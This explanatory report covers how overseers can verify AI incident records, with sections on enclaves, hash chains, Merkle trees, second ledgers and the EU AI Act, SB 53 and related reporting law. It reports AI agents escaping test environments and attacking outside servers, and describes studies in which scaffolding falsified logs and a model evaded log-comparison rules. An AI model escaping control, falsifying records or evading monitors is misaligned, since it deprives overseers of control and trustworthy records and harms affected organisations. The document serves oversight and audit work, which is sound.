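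The parties can limit what the answer reveals by adding noise, restricting repeated questions or releasing less detail. If the developers had published only that there were more than ten escapes, A and B could still have worked out that C had more than six, but not the exact number. If an enclave's answer is limited to one bit, each run can leak at most one bit, but 1,000 runs could still leak 1,000 bits. The parties therefore have to decide how much detail they need in the answer.

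Enclaves rely on hardware for their security, and Trask and colleagues note that researchers found several ways to break earlier ones, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Large models add to the risk because they need many processors, and the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model. Duddu and He's system, like many designs, does not claim to resist side-channel attacks on the hardware. It does hide which document in a database contained an answer, because the model reads every document in turn.

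Holders can reduce the danger by using attestation to identify processors with outdated internal software and refusing to use them. They can also avoid enclaves for simple questions, since secret sharing can add up counts without special hardware. For language models, there is currently no practical alternative that protects both the text and the model. An enclave is still better than sending secret questions directly to the developer, because an attacker has to find and exploit a flaw instead of just reading a log. But enclaves have been broken before, which is a good reason not to use them for material whose leak would be catastrophic, such as detailed information about weapons.

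The last objection is that the overseer has to know its question in advance. Investigators often begin by reading the records and notice something nobody would have thought to ask about. A researcher who has only invented data cannot do this, because it contains only what the holder put there. Private runtime monitoring is further limited because it checks one rule as events happen and keeps nothing that would help check a different rule later.

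Approved queries and enclaves are more flexible. As long as the full records remain with their holders, an overseer can ask a new question after seeing the last answer, which is impossible if only a summary remains. Each new program needs another review, but in the 2024 trial this took less than half an hour. A language model can also answer broad questions, such as whether anything in a set of transcripts looks like an attempt to avoid monitoring. Under the auditor in a box proposal, an outside evaluator would work inside the developer for a time, find out which questions are worth asking and set them up to run regularly. The evaluator would then return periodically to look for new questions and check that the enclave still receives the developer's real records.

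## Checking that records are genuine and that none is missing

An enclave or a joint computation gives the right answer only if the holders enter complete and genuine records. Records can fail to meet this condition in several ways, which need different checks. Suppose an agent sent four emails, but the log that reaches an overseer contains three. The agent's software may never have recorded the fourth, someone may have deleted the entry later, or the holder may have kept it but left it out of the copy it handed over. The overseer might also receive all four entries, one of them with a false recipient.

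| What went wrong | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | A second record of the same events, written by another party |
| Someone deleted the record | A fingerprint of the log and a count of its entries, deposited earlier with an outsider |
| Someone altered the record | The same deposited fingerprint |
| The holder left the record out of its answer | A proof that the answer contains every matching record under the deposited fingerprint |

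Cryptography works well against deletion, alteration and incomplete answers, because in each case a record existed and the holder may already have committed to it. It does very little about events that nobody recorded.

### Hash chains and deposited fingerprints

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If rᵢ is the record at position i and H is the hash function, then

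hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 10,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. But anyone who controls the log can hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, which takes a computer less than a second. If only the log's holder has the hashes, other parties therefore can't use them to detect changes the holder makes.

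To prevent this, the holder can commit to the log by depositing its latest hash with an outsider, such as a regulator. If the holder then rewrites the log, the new version will end in a different hash. The holder should also deposit the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents that design genetic sequences, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without the deposit, a log that has lost its last 2,000 entries looks like one that was always shorter.

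*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested a hash chain by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed changes to the last event, because no later entry contained its hash. A log's holder can also keep two versions and show one to its customers and the other to a regulator. Both versions are valid chains, so checking one alone won't reveal the other, and the customers and the regulator have to compare the hashes they received.

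Deposits also have to be frequent. A developer that deposits a hash every midnight can rewrite the day's entries until then, and so can an agent that takes over the machine. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) presented a method that takes little computation and prevents an attacker who captures a machine from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them without detection. But no cryptographic method can make a captured machine write accurate entries from then on.

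### Merkle trees

To check a single entry against the last hash of a chain, an overseer has to follow the chain through every later entry. A Merkle tree is much quicker. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. With four records, the calculation is

A = H(record 1), B = H(record 2), C = H(record 3), D = H(record 4)

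E = H(A, B), F = H(C, D)

root = H(E, F)

Suppose the holder has deposited the root and then hands over record 2 with hashes A and F. The overseer hashes record 2 to get B, combines A and B to get E, and combines E and F to get a root. If this matches the deposited root, record 2 was in the log in exactly this form.

Proving that one record belongs to a log takes two hashes if the log holds four records, and one more each time the log doubles in size. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on protecting travel data, gives the maximum as log₂ q hashes for q records. For a million records this is just under 20, so 20 hashes are enough, and at the common size of 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. The proof contains only hashes of the other records, and the method adds a random number to each record before hashing it, so the recipient cannot test guesses about their contents.

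A holder can also prove that it has only added entries to a log. If it deposits one root in June and another in July, a short consistency proof shows that the July log contains every June entry, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. The overseer has to keep the June root, because otherwise the holder could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree, as transparency.dev warns. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since Crosby and Wallach reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that their tree-based log handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits a second.

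### Proving that an answer leaves nothing out

A holder could prove that five records are genuine and withhold a sixth. In an unsorted tree, the holder can prove that a record is absent only by providing the whole tree, which *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) describes as too inefficient for most uses.

If the tree is sorted, the holder can show that a range is empty by producing only the two records on either side of it. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes this kind of proof. Suppose a developer sorts its agents' outgoing connections by time, and a hospital wants to know whether any occurred between 14:00 and 15:00. The developer produces one connection from 13:58 and another from 15:04, with the hashes that link each to the root. These hashes also reveal each record's position, because whoever checks them has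 to know at every level whether to put the next hash on the left or the right. If the records are at positions 412 and 413, there can't be another between them.

If some connections did take place in that hour, the holder can prove that it has handed over all of them. *MHOT* (2026), a design for blockchain databases, does this by counting. If rank(t) is the number of entries before time t, a complete answer satisfies

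number of records returned = rank(15:00) − rank(14:00)

For example, if the tree shows 412 entries before 14:00 and 417 before 15:00, a holder asked for the records between those times must return five. If it returns only four, it has left one out.

This only works for the field the holder sorted the tree by. A tree sorted by time can't directly prove that no agent contacted a particular server, so the holder would need a second tree sorted by destination. An overseer should therefore agree on the fields before the holder starts depositing roots. Someone also has to check the sorting, because a dishonest holder could put the 14:30 connection among the previous week's entries and then truthfully show that positions 412 and 413 are neighbours.

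An overseer may need only a total. A zero-knowledge proof lets a holder show that a statement about its records is true without revealing the records. For example, the holder could prove that exactly 11 of the records under the deposited root describe escapes, or that the whole tree is in the right order. The overseer checks the proof against the root. The holder does most of the computing, because producing the proof takes far more computing than counting the records. These proofs are much better suited to fixed fields, such as times and destinations, than to questions that require a language model to read transcripts.

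An attested audit can answer the same question inside a secure enclave, with much less computing. The program recalculates the root from the records it receives and stops if the result differs from the deposited root. Otherwise it computes the answer, which the processor signs along with the program's hash. The enclave trials of 2024 and 2026 put test questions to models and did not search logs, so they don't show how much computing it would take to audit millions of transcripts this way.

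### Events that nobody recorded

All these proofs start from the records the holder committed to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such proofs can miss. In its example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, and it contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

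Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem is general, using the same kind of argument that shows when views are not enough to answer a query. For any history in which the firm's claim is true, there is another that differs only by one unapproved email, which the agent's log omits and no independent party records. The overseer's records are identical in both histories, so no method of reading them can reliably confirm the claim. Signatures, hash chains and deposited hashes don't reveal the omission, because the missing email changes none of them. The proof assumes that independent parties record accurately, which real gateways may not always do. Zhao and colleagues invented the email case and have not tested their method.

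An auditor who follows Zhao and colleagues can find that a claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. Suppose the firm lost an hour of its approval log while moving to new storage. If no approval survives for an email from that hour, the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it. The auditor should report "undecidable" and give the lost log as the reason, because reporting a violation would treat a missing record as proof that nobody approved the email.

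An entry can also exist but contain too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures whether an action appears in the log (coverage) separately from whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct it. Its example is a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data returned. Such an entry counts towards coverage, but it wouldn't show, for example, whether the agent had read patients' files.

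### How OpenAI lost audit events without noticing

Records can go missing without any dishonesty. In November 2025 OpenAI split one large internal service into several smaller ones, and one of them lacked a setting it needed to publish audit logs for the company's API platform. According to OpenAI's account, the system therefore dropped audit events from the parts that had moved to that service. An unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the errors, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events.

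OpenAI learned of the loss from a customer. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, about three months after the migration, and deployed a fix in just over two hours. The missing events were administrative, such as the creation of API keys and changes to users, projects and rate limits. OpenAI could rebuild some of them from other databases, but not the details of who had made each change, including their network addresses. For some types of change, it could rebuild only the latest. A customer investigating a stolen account might therefore learn that someone had created a key but not who.

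A hash chain would have remained valid, because the dropped events never entered it. If each service had numbered its events before sending them to the log, the log would have jumped from event 8,120 to event 8,122, or stopped receiving numbers. A regular "nothing to report" entry would also have distinguished a quiet service from a broken one.

OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event. These should catch another large loss, but small losses are harder to detect. If a service logs 10,000 independent events on an average day, chance alone makes the daily number vary by about 100, so a fault that loses 1% of events would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. OpenAI also advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs for the period. These are useful because the fault at OpenAI could not have deleted them.

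### Recording at a point every action must pass

The most reliable way to find missing entries is to have another party record actions at a point that every action must pass through. An email has to pass through the mail gateway, and an agent that rents its model has to send every request to the model's provider. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a second record adds.

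A review of 16 agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log, but the software itself adds the entries, and the other thirteen keep no such log. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code. A second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16, but people did not check this part of the results.

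Gaps in records already occur in ordinary use. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffolding for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. Its logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. An overseer reading those logs would not learn that the model had first tried to do something else.

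Dai and colleagues then made another scaffolding falsify its own log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The log's hash chain was still valid in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which recorded messages to and from the model, programs started and files changed, revealed all 28 falsifications.

Checking a log against a second record detects alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, one AI model reading them detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%, and a panel of human volunteers detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, checking the logs against the ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false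 alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it found real gaps in 15 of them.

In an earlier test on unfamiliar log formats, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added more exceptions to its rules. An AI model that knew the rules also evaded them by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. This worked in all 35 attempts. A one-line change then stopped it by allowing each sentence in the ledger to match only one in the log.

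A second record can also contain false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the messages then contained the false result too. But the ledger had also recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed. Ideally, therefore, the second record should cover both what the model reads and what happens on the computer.

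The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers used. This is manageable, but the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers checked that assumption by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, which matched the ledger exactly. An AI company testing its own agents would both run the ledger and provide the model, so its copy would not be independent, and a cloud host or an outside evaluator would have to keep the second record.

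Proposals from 2026 go further and block actions that lack a record. In Kainan and Hershman's design, software keeps the session logs out of the agent's reach and signs a statement that links them to the code the agent produced. A gate then blocks the code's release if that statement is missing or invalid. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature doesn't show that the statement is complete or true, and doesn't prevent deletion. Tallam's architecture checks an agent at seven points between forming a plan and writing the audit entry, and every decision produces a record. In tests of its core software, each decision took less than ten microseconds, but Tallam has not yet evaluated the full system with live agents.

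In web security, the certificates that identify websites go into public logs built on Merkle trees. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) states the intention that browsers will eventually refuse any certificate missing from a log. Issuers would then have to log every certificate they wanted anyone to use. Similarly, a bank could refuse an agent's payment request unless it came with proof that an outside log already contained the request. This would give the agent's operator a strong reason to keep the log complete. It would not help if an agent broke into a victim's server or found a way around the gateway.

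### Records that expired or never existed

Some records are missing because the developer agreed not to keep them. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer has no text to search if an overseer asks about a customer's requests, though the customer may still have transcripts. If the contract allowed it, the developer could keep a hash of each transcript combined with a random number that only the customer stores. An overseer who obtained the transcripts and random numbers from the customer could then check that the transcripts were genuine and count how many were missing.

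Routine deletion causes a similar problem. If a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days and a hospital discovers an intrusion after 45, the hospital's log may be the only one left. A holder that keeps its records in a Merkle tree can delete a record's text but keep its hash, with a note of when and why it deleted the text. The overseer can then at least distinguish a record deleted on schedule from one that disappeared the day after the incident. As soon as investigators learn of an incident, they should ask every possible holder to suspend deletion, even before they know whose records they need.

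When other companies host a model, an overseer needs their logs as well as the developer's. If the model's weights are openly published, the overseer can't list everyone who runs a copy. It can still make a limited claim, such as that no agent escaped from three named hosts in June. For any broader claim, it has to rely on traces of the agents' actions, such as entries in victims' server logs.

### Estimating how many incidents are in nobody's records

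Two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose developers' records contain 60 incidents, outside reports contain 40, and 24 are in both. The developers knew about 24 of the 40 incidents that outsiders reported, or 60%. If they also knew about 60% of all incidents, then their 60 incidents imply a total of 100. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents with m in common, the estimated total is

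N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are in neither. This estimate is imprecise because of chance. With lists of this size, a 95% range for the total is roughly 80 to 120, so between 4 and 44 incidents could be missing from both lists.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being in one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other. Serious incidents tend to attract everyone's attention, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the same incidents divide as follows.

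| | Developers' records | Outside reports | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 25 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Minor incidents | 35 | 16 | 4 | 140 |
| All, calculated together | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 170 incidents instead of 100 and raises the number in neither list from 24 to 94. Nearly all of these 94 are minor. The estimate for minor incidents is unreliable because it depends on only four incidents that appear in both lists.

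The overlap is also too large when developers learn of incidents from the press. If victims who complain to a developer then see no need to report the incident elsewhere, the overlap becomes too small and the estimate too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If the overseer had failed to recognise four of the 24 shared incidents as matches, the estimate would have risen to 120. A third list can help measure the dependence between pairs of lists, but only with a further assumption about how all three are related.

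The estimate can't include incidents that had no chance of appearing in any list, however many lists are used. For example, it leaves out an intrusion if the agent ran on private hardware and the victim never noticed. The estimate of 24 missing incidents is therefore a useful warning that the lists are incomplete, but more than 24 could be missing.

### Random draws, reports from staff and refusals

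Auditors have other ways to detect missing records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and would cost around $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at this level largely trust the company's statements, so they can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months checking samples of logs and repeating some of the company's tests, which can reveal selective reporting but not problems in systems they did not sample. Only the two highest levels are meant to detect most concealment, and in January 2026 the researchers considered one very difficult at best and the other infeasible. Most audits possible today therefore must assume that the company has not hidden anything important.

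For the highest levels, the researchers recommend random draws of logs. The auditor must draw from a list that the developer cannot secretly shorten, because a random sample of an incomplete archive doesn't show what is missing. For instance, the auditor could choose 300 requests at random from a cloud host's traffic records and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts were missing, the auditor would have a 95% chance of asking for at least one of them. The developer should deposit a root before the draw so that it can't invent a transcript afterwards.

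Auditors can also compare the logged runs with the total computing power the company used. If the data centres supplied a million processor-hours and the logged runs used only 900,000, the company has to explain the rest. This could reveal a large undisclosed training run, but not a single escape, which uses too little computing power to show up in the total.

Employees may know about systems that appear on no list, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. An employee can tell an auditor where to look, which a random draw can't do. But staff reports are also incomplete, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if few people knew about the system or those who did feared losing their jobs.

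The researchers say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). They cite auditing standards as precedents and call for fair arbitration of disputes. Under one of these standards, ISA 705, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence about a company's accounts normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than concluding that the accounts are false.

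A refusal to give access is stronger evidence of concealment when innocent companies would rarely refuse. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding an escape. If 80% of developers with something to hide would refuse access, and 20% of the others would too, a refusal raises that chance to about 31%. That justifies a closer investigation but does not prove concealment. If privacy law gave every developer a good reason to refuse, the auditor would learn almost nothing from a refusal. A refusal is harder to excuse and more informative if the company had already agreed which records it must keep and produce.

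## Legal duties and powers to hand over records

Laws can specify in advance which records a company must keep and who may demand them after an incident. None of the main laws in force in October 2026 gives one overseer all the records of an incident that involves several companies. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but the EU has postponed the Act's rules on keeping logs. The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, and California requires only short reports on very severe incidents.

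| Rule | Who must act | Record | Recipient and time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs | Keeps them at least six months | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs | Keeps them at least six months | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident report | National authority or EU AI Office; 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, December 2027 |
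| AI Act, Article 91 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documents and information | European Commission; date set in the request | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident report | State Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Safety incident report | State office; 72 hours | January 2027 |
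| US securities rules | Listed company | Notice of a material cyber incident | The public; four business days | Already in force |

### Logs that companies must keep in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants. A system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, usually the developer.

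*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make a system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The provider of a recruitment agent might therefore log that the agent called a tool but not what data it sent to the tool.

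Under Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must keep these logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. A system's purpose may call for a longer period, and data protection law may set a different one. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Three years after an incident, an overseer could therefore still find out how a system was supposed to work, but the logs of what it did might no longer exist.

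A cloud company that only rents out servers is normally neither a provider nor a deployer, so these articles don't require it to keep any records. Yet its traffic records are among the best checks on a developer's own logs. National authorities can demand a provider's logs under Article 21 if they give reasons, but they can only demand logs the provider controls.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how their high-risk systems perform after release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

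The Omnibus also postponed the logging rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates cover Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so in practice monitoring and incident reporting should also begin in December 2027.

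### Serious incident reports in the EU

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises products) in the country where the incident happened. The Act defines four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

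The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a likely causal link to its system, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Since finding the cause may require records from several holders, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

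The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. But Article 73 does not require the host or the victim to preserve logs.

The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. If an incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

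The Omnibus created another reporting route for high-risk systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with some exceptions. These providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose a developer with a representative in Ireland sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, and the tool discriminates against applicants in Poland. The Polish authority would ordinarily receive the report and notify the Commission. Under the new route, the report goes to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. The AI Office could also inform the Polish authority, but the new paragraph doesn't require it to.

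### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models ("models with systemic risk" in the Act) must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds time limits, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories.

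On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Providers remain responsible for their answers even when their lawyers submit them.

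The Commission could use Article 91 to demand transcripts if it needed them to judge compliance. But the Act sets no minimum retention period for a general-purpose model's transcripts, so the provider may have deleted them by then. Article 91 also covers only the model's provider, so the Commission couldn't use it to obtain a victim's server logs.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model when documents are insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to source code or through an API (the interface that programs use to send requests to the model). An evaluation creates new records, so it doesn't depend on what the developer kept, but it tests the model's current behavior and cannot recover what an agent did in an earlier run.

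The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers to request information about the AI systems it supervises. A company may ignore a simple request, and if it replies, it can be fined only for incorrect or misleading information. If the AI Office adopts a formal decision instead, the company can also be fined for incomplete information. An overseer trying to establish that something did not happen should therefore insist on a formal decision, because a true but partial reply would be of little use.

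The AI Office can also inspect a company, copy its records, question its staff and seal its premises. The Office can enter only premises in the EU, which is a serious limit when a developer's main offices and servers are in California. Remote inspections may help.

The Commission used its powers over models within a month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had been asked about security. About 20 had been asked about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

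The Commission did not name the companies at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) describes the requests as binding. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that they are a step before any formal investigation. On 11 October Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that the requests did not establish any breach. News reports give the subjects of the questions but do not list the records requested, so it is unclear whether the Commission asked for logs from that summer's break-ins.

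Staffing will limit what the Commission can do with the answers. Its AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Forty people can study documents from ten companies, but they could not read the transcripts of millions of agent runs.

### The federal gap and California's narrow definition

The United States has no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September 2026. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states have laws on notifying people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety,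 and it can compel them to produce documents during an investigation. But an agent could escape from a test without triggering any of these duties.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), its analysis of SB 53, summarises the duties in the state's new law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the starting date as 1 January 2026. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

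- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

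This statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

This definition explains why the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly fell outside SB 53. An attack on servers that injures nobody and costs much less than $1 billion can meet the definition only if the agents deceived the developer. An agent can exploit a gap in a network without misleading anyone, though agents that evade their controls are arguably deceiving whoever set them. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that decides an incident does not meet the definition has no duty to send the state the evidence behind that decision.

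A developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not transcripts or logs. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If they black out parts of the safety documents they publish, they must keep the full text for five years.

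Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. Critics doubt that the evidence will be reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious weakness because a developer decides for itself whether an incident meets the definition, and the state can't tell an unreported incident from one that never happened.

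Illinois' SB 315 covers yearly audits, which could help if auditors are allowed to compare the logs with outside records. Two California proposals would build up the auditing profession. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Neither approach helps much if auditors see only a company's written policies. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the time limit for reports to 72 hours, but faster reporting doesn't help the state verify the reports.

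### Incidents that fall between the laws

Most of these duties fall on the developer but depend on harm, which the victim usually discovers. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and deletes files at a hospital, and a patient's treatment goes wrong. The developer knows that the agent escaped but not that anyone was hurt. The hospital knows about the patient but may think a human hacker deleted the files. Neither has enough information to recognise a reportable AI incident, although their combined records would show one.

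An incident can also go unreported because the model involved has not been released. Article 73 covers systems "placed on the Union market", and the rules for general-purpose models also depend on a provider making a model available there. Both may therefore not have applied to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That argument is strongest when the company later releases the model, or when the incident reveals a flaw in how it manages risk for models already on the market. It is weaker for a prototype that the company never releases, even though a prototype with fewer safeguards may be more dangerous.

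A bill in the US Congress would instead require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The requirement would cover escapes that harm nobody and test models that never reach the market. Developers could object that deliberate tests provoke such attempts all the time, so a regulator might receive thousands of trivial reports. One answer would be to have developers report only totals for behaviour inside a test environment, but file an individual report whenever an agent reaches an outside system.

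Warnings can be delayed when they have to cross a border, as with OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Whoever runs such a portal needs to know quickly in order to secure it and save its server logs. The European and Californian time limits don't ensure this, because they apply only to reports to European and Californian authorities. Australia's data breach law mainly places duties on the organisation that holds the personal information, and that organisation can't act on an intrusion it doesn't know about.

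Suppose a developer discovers an intrusion 40 days after it happened and reports it to its home state 15 days later. The state then takes 10 days to warn the victim abroad, so the warning arrives on day 65. If the victim deletes its server logs after 60 days, its part of the evidence will already be gone, although nobody missed a deadline. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly, as soon as the developer can identify it, would prevent much of this delay.

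### What authorities may pass on

Authorities that obtain records cannot share them freely. Under *Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities in the EU can exchange confidential information, with extra restrictions for high-risk systems used by police, border or asylum authorities. They can also share it with a regulator outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement with that country. Without such an agreement, an Australian regulator might receive a warning but not the transcript behind it.

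A regulator that requests an inquiry may not see the evidence gathered. Under the Omnibus, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to examine a system that the Office supervises. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, and then report major developments and the outcome "without disclosing any confidential information".

Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, as SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out. This reduces what a thief could steal but makes it harder to connect incidents. If an authority closes a case in March and deletes the logs, it cannot compare them with logs from a similar intrusion in June. Keeping a hash of each log would not solve this, because hashes match only exact copies.

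California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it must first consider trade secrets and security. The statute does not mention foreign regulators or outside auditors, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

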